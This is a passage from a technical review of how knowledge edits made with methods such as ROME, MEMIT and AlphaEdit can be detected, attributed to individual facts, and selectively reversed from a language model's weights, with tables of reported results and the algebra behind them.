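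The table shows this for a rank-one update to a matrix of independent Gaussian entries that is four times as wide as it is high, the shape of the output matrix in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Strength is the singular value of the update divided by the largest singular value of the random matrix. The other columns give the cosine between the leading singular vectors and the true directions of the update.

| Strength of the update | Cosine on the output side (residual) | Cosine on the input side (key) |
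|---|---|---|
| Below 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The key side is harder to recover because it has four times as many entries. The investigator also has to multiply the vector on that side by C to get the key, which can magnify the error.

Trained weights have strong directions of their own, so these figures are only an illustration. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) studies how strong a LoRA fine-tuning update must be to produce a new leading singular vector in real pretrained weights, but it does not study knowledge edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the singular values of an edited matrix in Llama-2-7B as sequential edits accumulated. The largest kept growing, while the smallest hardly changed.

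### Inferring the new object

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents EditScope, a method that infers an edit's new object from the edited matrix, without any prompt about the fact. The input is always the same five made-up tokens, and training examples differ only in the edited matrix, which EditScope inserts into the model. It then trains the other weights of one layer until the model responds to each matrix with that edit's new object.

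The training set had 600 matrices, each with one CounterFact edit, and the edits came from 20 relations. With ROME, EditScope identified the right object for 99% of new edits in GPT-2 XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama-3-8B and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. For relations not in the training set, accuracy was between 87% and nearly 100%. With MEMIT, accuracy was 91% on Qwen2.5 but 66% on Mistral-7B, and with AlphaEdit it was below 3% on both models tested. The study attributes the high figures to overfitting, meaning that ROME makes the new object far more probable than it needs to be. AlphaEdit apparently does this less.

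A simpler classifier predicts the relation from a compressed version of the edited matrix. With 30 possible relations, it was right in 65% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 57% on GPT-J and 27% on Llama-3, compared with about 4% for a random baseline.

These results depend on the original weights more than they seem to. The training matrices are apparently all edits of the same original model, so an investigator would need that model, or a close substitute, to produce them. An investigator who had the original could instead subtract its weights from those of the edited model.

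All the tracing tests used one edit at a time. EditScope gives a single object, so for a batch of 100 edits an investigator would need 100 objects and a way to match them to subjects. Knowing the object also does little to identify the subject. If the object is "goaltender", for example, the subject could be any of many different people.

### Removing the leading singular directions

The same study also undoes edits without knowing what they were. It computes the singular value decomposition of W′, deletes the k largest terms and puts the remaining matrix back into the model. The table shows the results for 310 single ROME edits. An old output counts as restored if the model's next token is the same as before the edit.

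| Model | Old output restored, k = 1 | Old output restored, best k up to 15 | New object still produced, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% | 25% |

The differences between models match how clearly the edit stands out. The study compared the rows of each leading term with those of the true update. In the study's matrix layout, these rows are directions in the layer's output, so the comparison concerns the residual rather than the key. The first term's cosine with the true update was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama-3. In Llama-3 the next three terms had cosines between 0.25 and 0.37, so the edit was spread over several terms.

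A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL must therefore be about as strong as anything the model learned in training. Ma and colleagues report that the weight changes they checked were much smaller than the original matrix, but they don't say which models or methods they checked.

The cosine of 0.98 suggests that an investigator could search for the subject of a single ROME edit in GPT-2 XL without the original weights. They would multiply the first key-side singular vector by C and compare the result with the keys of candidate names. The study did not try this, and it is uncertain how much error the multiplication would add.

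In further tests with 1,000 edits in one batch, the best results for MEMIT were 59% of old outputs restored in GPT-J, 67% in Mistral-7B and 47% in Qwen2.5. The best results for AlphaEdit were 81% in GPT-2 XL and 63% in Llama-3. Applying the edits in ten successive batches of 100 gave similar figures for the models tested both ways.

The number of deleted terms, k, does not reliably indicate the number of edits. With AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL, the best k was 475 for a single edit and 550 for a thousand. In Llama-3, it was 2,162 for one edit, more than half of all the terms, and 1,065 for a thousand. The study also picked the best k by comparing outputs with those of the original model, which the investigator would not have.

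Deleting terms can at least show that a matrix has been edited, a problem that *Has this Fact been Edited?* left to future work. As k rose from 0 to 15, the continuations of ordinary Wikipedia text changed more often in edited models than in unedited ones. Edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per text, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama-3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

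This kind of reversal removes all the edits in a batch together. It doesn't match deleted terms to individual edits, and because singular vectors are generally mixtures of edits, deleting fewer terms would not cleanly remove only some of the edits.

### Undoing chosen edits and keeping the rest

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo some edits in a batch and leave the others in place. The investigator has the edited model and a list of subjects and relations to reverse, but knows nothing about the other edits. A detector would have to supply the list, and Jiang and colleagues did not test what happens when the list contains errors.

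The method keeps the largest singular terms of W′, 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the other models, and changes them from within:

1. Every entry of their left and right singular vectors gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. All gates start at 0.9.
2. After gating, the method rescales each vector to its original length and reassembles the matrix, adding back the smaller terms unchanged.
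3. Training adjusts the gates so that the model's next-token probabilities for the chosen facts approach those of a reference model. The reference is the edited model with all 256 or 512 leading terms deleted, which stands in for the missing original.
4. A penalty discourages any change in the layer's output at tokens other than the last token of the subject.

For methods that edit several layers, this happens one layer at a time, from highest to lowest. The training objective has no term for the edits to be kept.

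Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. Using rephrased prompts, they measured how often the resulting model's next token matched the edited model's for kept edits and the original model's for reversed edits. As a baseline, they used AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts chosen for reversal again, towards the outputs of the reference model. The table gives the percentages for MEMIT on CounterFact, averaged over two runs, with kept edits first and reversed edits second.

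| Model | No reversal | Leading terms deleted | Gates | Re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100 / 47 | 48 / 83 | 84 / 82 | 90 / 79 |
| GPT-J | 100 / 35 | 18 / 40 | 58 / 40 | 94 / 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 24 | 25 / 63 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 / 13 | 10 / 60 | 55 / 59 | 80 / 54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 / 21 | 24 / 61 | 55 / 59 | 77 / 59 |

The raw figures for GPT-2 XL overstate how well the gates work. Before any reversal, the model already gave the old answer for 47% of the facts to be reversed, presumably because many edits did not carry over to the rephrased prompt. And 48% of the kept answers survived even when all the leading terms were removed. If the gates did not change those answers, they preserved about 69% of the answers that removing all the leading terms would have changed in GPT-2 XL, and about 41% in Llama-3.

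On the reversed edits, the gates came within a point or two of the reference model for all five models. Their success on these edits depends mainly on how well the reference imitates the original. The reference imitated the original GPT-J poorly, and the gates raised agreement with the original only from 35% to 40% while changing 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

Re-editing kept more of the other edits than the gates did in all five models, and it reversed the chosen edits about as well. Results on zsRE were more mixed. With MEMIT, the gates kept 85% of the other edits in Mistral-7B and re-editing kept 56%, but in GPT-J re-editing kept 79% and the gates kept 69%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing does more damage when many facts are reversed and subjects repeat. This is plausible, since facts about one subject usually share a key, but Jiang and colleagues do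 not report results for repeated subjects separately.

Reversing one fact at a time was usually easier, but not with MEMIT in GPT-J. In that setting, the gates for one CounterFact fact left only 60% of the other 99 answers unchanged, compared with 99% for re-editing.

After 1,000 edits, of which the method again reversed 50, the results became less even. The table again gives kept edits first.

| Dataset and method | GPT-2 XL, gates | GPT-2 XL, re-editing | Llama-3-8B, gates | Llama-3-8B, re-editing |
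|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 61 / 79 | 74 / 73 | 28 / 30 | 100 / 0 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 76 / 80 | 89 / 79 | 44 / 55 | 56 / 62 |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 72 / 98 | 41 / 100 | 38 / 2 | 90 / 0 |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 81 / 98 | 58 / 100 | 43 / 46 | 14 / 37 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to edits becoming entangled as their number grows. For MEMIT in Llama-3, general damage to the model may explain more of the weakness. The edited model gave none of the old answers for the 50 facts, and its output probabilities differed from the original model's much more than they did with the other methods. Re-editing had no effect on this model's answers to the chosen facts, so its perfect score for kept edits on CounterFact doesn't show that the edits can be separated.

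The number of terms also limits what the gates can do. With 1,000 independent edits, ΔW has rank 1,000 in GPT-2 XL, but the gates act on only 256 terms, which is too few to contain a separate direction for each edit.

### Whether the edits were really separated

Jiang and colleagues conclude that different edits occupy sparse parts of the leading singular terms and can be separated when their number is moderate. Their results show that one can often change the answers about chosen facts while preserving many of the others, which is a weaker result than finding the part of the weight change that belongs to each edit.

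Re-editing makes the difference clear. Suppose an edit contributed r aᵀ to the matrix, where a is its address vector. A second edit that cancels its effect at the key k adds −r bᵀ, with bᵀk = aᵀk. What remains is

r (a − b)ᵀ,

which gives zero at k but usually not at other inputs. The old answer returns, yet the matrix still contains the first edit's component and now a second one as well. Re-editing identifies nothing in the weights, and on CounterFact it kept the other edits better than the gates did.

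The gates do not remove a component either. The method rescales every gated vector to its original length, so each singular term keeps its full strength. If one term consisted of a single unwanted edit, the gates could change its direction but not remove it. The gates also have a great deal of freedom, since Llama-3 has about 9.4 million of them per edited layer, trained on 50 prompts.

Different gates can produce nearly the same behaviour. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, gating both sides of the singular vectors gave 74% agreement on kept edits and 96% on reversed ones, while gating only the key side gave 77% and 97%. Since these are different changes to the weights, agreement on outputs cannot show that either change matches the component the editor added.

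The original editing prompts are a harder test, because training used only rephrased ones. With ROME on CounterFact, the gates restored the old answer to the original prompt in 59% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 49% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Llama-3, compared with 96%, 84% and 76% for rephrased prompts. If the method had removed an edit's component completely, the prompt's wording should matter much less. In many cases the gates seem to have weakened the edit just enough to restore the old answer to the rephrased prompt.

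One part of the design, the penalty on changes at other tokens, does fit the idea that subject keys separate the edits. Without it, agreement on kept edits in GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%. The penalty pushes the gates towards a change that responds to the chosen subjects and little else, much as an address vector does. This could explain the selective effect even if the edits are not sparse in the singular vectors.

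Overlap between keys should make selective reversal harder. In the earlier two-edit example with a whitened cosine of 0.99, MEMIT's response at k₁ was 0.522 r₁ + 0.431 r₂. To restore the old output there, a method has to remove edit 2's contribution as well as edit 1's, even though edit 2 is supposed to stay. It also has to leave the response at k₂ unchanged, although the two keys are almost identical. The old output is a questionable target in any case, because without edit 1 the output at k₁ would still have contained 0.9 r₂.

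But Jiang and colleagues did not measure or vary the similarity of the keys, so the losses they found cannot yet be attributed to overlap. The number of edited layers may matter more. SimIE, a method that adjusts successive ROME edits to resemble a batch, changes only one layer. On Llama-3 and CounterFact, the gates reversed 74% of the chosen SimIE edits and kept 80% of the others, compared with 59% and 55% for MEMIT. Because the subjects come from the same dataset, their keys should overlap to a similar degree in both cases, although the layers and the whitening differ.

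Two additions to the experiment would help settle this. Jiang and colleagues made the edits themselves, so they could compare the change that the gates make in each layer with the true component of each reversed edit. They could also vary how similar the 50 kept subjects are to the 50 reversed ones, while keeping the model, editing method and batch size fixed. If overlap causes the losses, agreement on kept edits should fall as the whitened cosine between the two groups rises.

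## Making edits easier to tell apart

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce interference between edits. They measured whether the edits succeed and whether the model retains other facts, but none seems to have measured how accurately an investigator can assign a weight change to its edits. The consequences for attribution therefore have to be derived from the algebra.

### Merging facts about one subject

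*MEMIT-Merge* groups the edits in a batch by subject and optimises one value per subject to produce the right answer to all of that subject's edited prompts. With 100 facts about John Smith, this raised the success rate from 0.38 to 0.71 on Llama-3-8B, from 0.31 to 0.67 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.30 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.27 to 0.51 on GPT-J. When every fact had a different subject, merging hardly changed the results.

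The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's rate is around 50%. MEMIT's rate is near 50% at about ten facts per subject, so the 90% figure probably refers to batches of about that size. A single vector apparently can't reliably supply a hundred different answers.

After merging, attribution is by subject. If the editor enters each subject once and the keys are linearly independent, an investigator who knows the subjects can recover each joint residual. With plain MEMIT, the investigator can't do this because the number of facts is unknown.

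The facts within a group have no components of their own, but leave-one-out attribution is still possible. Suppose the editor drops one fact and optimises the subject's value again. The keys in the batch stay the same, and so does the subject's address vector a. In the lowest edited layer, the weight change differs by

(r_all − r_without) a,

where the two residuals come from optimising with and without the fact. These differences need not add up to the whole edit, and each one requires a new optimisation.

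Some evidence supports treating the subject as the unit. For two example subjects, Dai and colleagues calculated how strongly each residual contributes to the response at an edited key. As they added facts about the same subject, the weight of the key's own fact fell and the weights of the other facts about that subject grew. The weights of facts about other subjects remained negligible.

RoSE, a method by Liu, Si and colleagues, modifies joint editing by averaging each relation's gradients over several phrasings before combining the relations, and by replacing C with the identity matrix. RoSE raised success on questions phrased as instructions from about 75% to 87% for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without C, the rows of ΔW span the raw keys, so an investigator no longer needs to estimate C, but cross-talk then depends on how similar the raw keys are.

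### Removing what names have in common

*SUIT* removes directions that many names share from each key before computing the weight change. If the columns of U are those directions, the new key is

k′ = k − UUᵀk.

SUIT also restricts each residual to two learned directions, one that mainly raises the new answer's score and one that mainly lowers the old answer's score. It then puts the new keys and residuals into AlphaEdit's formula.

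The table gives results for 1,000 CounterFact edits in ten batches of 100. The first number is the percentage of edits that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of answers about neighbouring subjects that stayed the same.

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76 / 28 | 97 / 31 | 100 / 74 |
| GPT-J | 92 / 36 | 98 / 49 | 99 / 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83 / 9 | 97 / 43 | 99 / 72 |

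Most of the protection for neighbours comes from the keys. On Llama-3, changing only the keys preserved 75% of the neighbouring answers, while changing only the residuals preserved 45%.

SUIT probably reduces cross-talk between typical edits, though the study did not measure the overlap between edits before and after removing the shared directions. For neighbouring subjects, the response to the shared part of a key was 0.02 times the size of the whole response, compared with 0.81 times for AlphaEdit. But SUIT's step, like AlphaEdit's projection, does not make the residuals of nearly identical keys easier to separate.

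*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) did measure overlap before and after a step similar to SUIT's projection, but on artificial keys. Each key combined a direction common to all keys, one of 64 topic directions and a random part. Subtracting the average key lowered the mean squared length of the cross-talk from 4.20 to 2.57 in a memory of 1,024 items. The largest cosine between two keys fell only from 0.43 to 0.40, because keys on the same topic still shared their topic direction. SUIT removes more than the average, but the keys of closely related products or people may still be similar after its projection.

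*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) argues that when edits are applied one after another, a component common to all the updates makes unrelated edits interfere systematically, and that subtracting the mean removes this interference.

Removing shared directions could help more with finding the edited subjects. Suppose a common vector gives every pair of names a cosine of 0.4, and the rest of each key is random. With 100 edits in GPT-J, an unedited name would score about 0.63 in the search by Sun and colleagues, and removing the common vector would lower that to about 0.08. An edited name whose key has a cosine of 0.9 with the editor's version of the key would still score at least about 0.83 after the removal, if the difference in wording changed only the part of the key that isn't shared.

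An investigator can get this benefit from an ordinary MEMIT update by removing the shared directions from the recovered span and from every candidate's key, then running the search as before. Nobody seems to have tried this with real names.

### Giving each edit its own directions

Another approach makes new updates perpendicular to earlier ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) presents GLIME, which stores a basis for the directions that past updates used. Before each step, GLIME removes those directions from the rows of the new gradient.

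Suppose two edits have keys of length one with cosine ρ, and each update initially has rows parallel to its own key. The second update can use only the part of k₂ orthogonal to k₁. It therefore has no effect at k₁, but it must compensate for the first edit's contribution at k₂. As with exact EMMET, the second address vector must be about seven times as long at ρ = 0.99 as without overlap. If the two keys are identical, k₂ has no orthogonal part, and the second fact cannot be written in this way.

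Perpendicular updates make attribution easy for an editor who keeps a basis for each step's directions, because multiplying the total ΔW by the projection onto one step's directions returns that step's update exactly. Someone who has only the total gains much less, because different pairs of edits with perpendicular keys can produce the same total.

*DSCA* (2026) applies the idea to concepts in models that process images and text. It proves that if the subspaces for different concepts are exactly perpendicular, an edit in one cannot change the hidden state's projection onto another. An investigator who knew the subspaces could therefore measure each concept's contribution, though edits to the same concept would still be mixed together.

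### Changing the residuals

Some methods do not change the keys. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the hidden states for a statement with the new answer and one with the model's current answer. They then remove the main directions of unrelated statements with a similar structure from this difference. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, their method succeeded on 94.2% of zsRE edits and 98.7% of CounterFact edits, compared with 87.1% and 94.6% for MEMIT. On CounterFact, it preserved 83.1% of unrelated facts, compared with 88.3% for MEMIT.

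Removing a common direction should make residuals less parallel, which would help an investigator count the edits and identify their subjects. But Yu and colleagues train a small module on all the edits together instead of writing these residuals with MEMIT's formula, so the result has no separate term for each edit.

The method of Dai and colleagues aligns the residuals of similar keys, and about 90% of its edits succeeded in batches of 10,000. This alignment should make attribution harder, so a high success rate is weak evidence that edits are easy to tell apart.

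Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, concentrate each change in the entries of the value vector where the product of the value and its gradient is large. They did this to protect the model's general abilities, but the zeros it leaves in the residuals might also help attribution. If different edits used different entries, mixtures of residuals would have fewer zeros than the originals, which an investigator could use to rule mixtures out. Strong overlap between keys would weaken this pattern, because MEMIT's adjustment itself mixes the residuals.

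### Moving edits into a separate module

Yan and colleagues place an adapter between the key and the output matrix. Their Robust Edit Pathway computes

k̂ = k + gate(k) · projection(k).

The gate determines whether the projection changes each token's key. Training moves the keys of a subject's other names, and of the same name in other contexts, towards the key used for the edit. A second loss term keeps that key in place.

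On Llama-2-7B, the adapter raised ROME's success with alternative names from 61% to 88% for names used in training, and from 63% to 76% for new ones. MEMIT's success rose from 73% to 90% for names used in training, and from 73% to 84% for new ones. The share of related facts that stayed intact fell by at most 1.6 percentage points across the four editing methods tested.

These tests used one edit at a time, and the training objective does not push the keys of different subjects apart. The results show that one subject's keys can be made more consistent, but they do not show that the edits in a batch become easier to separate.

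A module like this could help with attribution if an editor used it to give every subject an artificial key perpendicular to all the others. G would then be diagonal, and no edit would receive cross-talk as long as every name was mapped to the right key. The adapter would instead have the difficult task of telling similar names apart, but the gate would at least record when the adapter was active.

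The edit still goes into the original output matrix, so an investigator needs both the matrix and the adapter. Keys from the original model no longer match the keys the edited matrix receives when the gate is open.

TANSAR goes further and stores edits in a separate matrix, as a plain sum of one term per edit:

M = Σ βᵢ zᵢkᵢᵀ.

Here zᵢ is the value to add to the hidden state and βᵢ is a weight. A registry keeps kᵢ, zᵢ and βᵢ for each edit, and deleting an edit subtracts its term exactly. Since no term depends on the other edits, each edit's component equals its leave-one-out difference.

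The drawback is more cross-talk. If two keys of length one have a cosine of 0.5 and equal weights, the output at one key contains half of the other key's value. In the earlier two-edit example with g = 10, MEMIT reduced this share to 5%. With 4,096 artificial keys, after subtracting the average, the right edit's term made up 0.8% of the summed lengths of all the terms. Among the 32 best-matching edits, it made up 9%. The registry shows exactly what each edit contributed, but the output may still not come mainly from one edit.

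Abdulla and colleagues deal with this by selecting a chain of stored facts, then adding only the terms for those facts. In a simulated test with questions that required several facts, this method answered 99.5% correctly, compared with 1.3% for reading the whole matrix. Attribution therefore depends mostly on the selection step. The simulation did not include text generation by a language model.

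Storing edits in a separate module also leaves the old facts in the original weights. This may be acceptable for a correction, but it is a poor way to erase a phone number, because anyone who can remove the module gets the unedited model back.

### Keeping records

An editor can make attribution much easier, without changing the editing method, by saving K, R and C for each edited layer. Anyone with these records can compute every address vector aᵢ and split ΔW into the components rᵢaᵢ, exactly except for rounding.

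The same records also give the leave-one-out difference without another run of MEMIT. The response at kᵢ consists of the edit's own share and the cross-talk:

ΔWkᵢ = Hᵢᵢrᵢ + (1 − Hᵢᵢ)ΔW₋ᵢkᵢ, with Hᵢᵢ = aᵢkᵢ.

Solving for ΔW₋ᵢkᵢ and inserting the result into the earlier formula for the difference gives

ΔW − ΔW₋ᵢ = (rᵢ − ΔWkᵢ) aᵢ / (1 − Hᵢᵢ).

When an edit keeps nearly all of its residual, both rᵢ − ΔWkᵢ and 1 − Hᵢᵢ are small, so the calculation needs more precision than a 16-bit copy of the weights provides.

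The editor still has to choose between the two definitions. To compute exact leave-one-out differences above the lowest edited layer, the editor needs to save enough to repeat the run, including the prompts, random prefixes, settings and order of the edits.

The storage is small compared with the model. For GPT-J, K and R contain 20,480 numbers for each edit in each layer. Over six layers, that is about half a megabyte per edit at 32-bit precision, or 4.9 gigabytes for 10,000 edits. C takes another 6.4 gigabytes, but the same copy can be used for every batch computed on the same original model.

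An auditor should not accept such records just because they reproduce ΔW, since a false set of mixed keys and residuals can reproduce it equally well. The auditor also has to compute the keys from the listed names, using the original model, and check that each residual leads to the stated answer. Keeping these records conflicts with the purpose of edits that erase private information, because the records list the people whose information the editor wanted to remove.

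Records can also help explain a changed answer. In a model with one edited layer, the editor can subtract an edit's leave-one-out difference and run the prompt again. If the old answer returns, the edit was necessary for the change, though other edits may have been necessary too.

### Putting similar subjects in different batches

An editor could also put subjects with similar keys into different batches and save the weights after each batch. The weight change from each batch then contains only one of the similar keys. For two keys with a cosine of 0.99, this avoids the tenfold growth in errors that can occur when an investigator separates them within one batch. The saved copies are essential because the total weight change across batches contains both keys.

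No one seems to have tested this kind of grouping. The closest experiment is by Yu and colleagues, who compared batches of similar and varied facts on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT succeeded on 86% of varied facts from zsRE. When all the facts were about capital cities, it succeeded on 71% in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in a batch with both languages. The similar and varied facts came from different sources, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how similar their keys were. They also did not test whether spreading the capital-city facts over several batches helped.

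Splitting a batch can itself do harm. *SUIT* applied the same 1,000 edits in batches of different sizes. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Model and method | Batches of 1 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama-3, AlphaEdit | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0 | 75 | 92 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99 | 99 | 98 |

AlphaEdit's formula includes the keys of earlier batches and protects them, which probably explains much of the difference. This is a reason to use a method of this kind to separate similar subjects. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found that most scores fell as MEMIT and EMMET batches on Llama-3 grew from 16 to 4,096 edits. That comparison favours smaller batches, but it concerns how many edits a single update can hold, so it does not show that dividing a fixed set of edits is harmless.

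The number of batches depends on the largest group of similar subjects. Ten phones from one series would need ten batches if no two were different enough to share a batch, but each batch could also include many unrelated edits. Grouping does not remove cross-talk in the final model. With plain MEMIT, a later edit can still overwrite an earlier one with a similar key, even though the saved weights show exactly what each update added.
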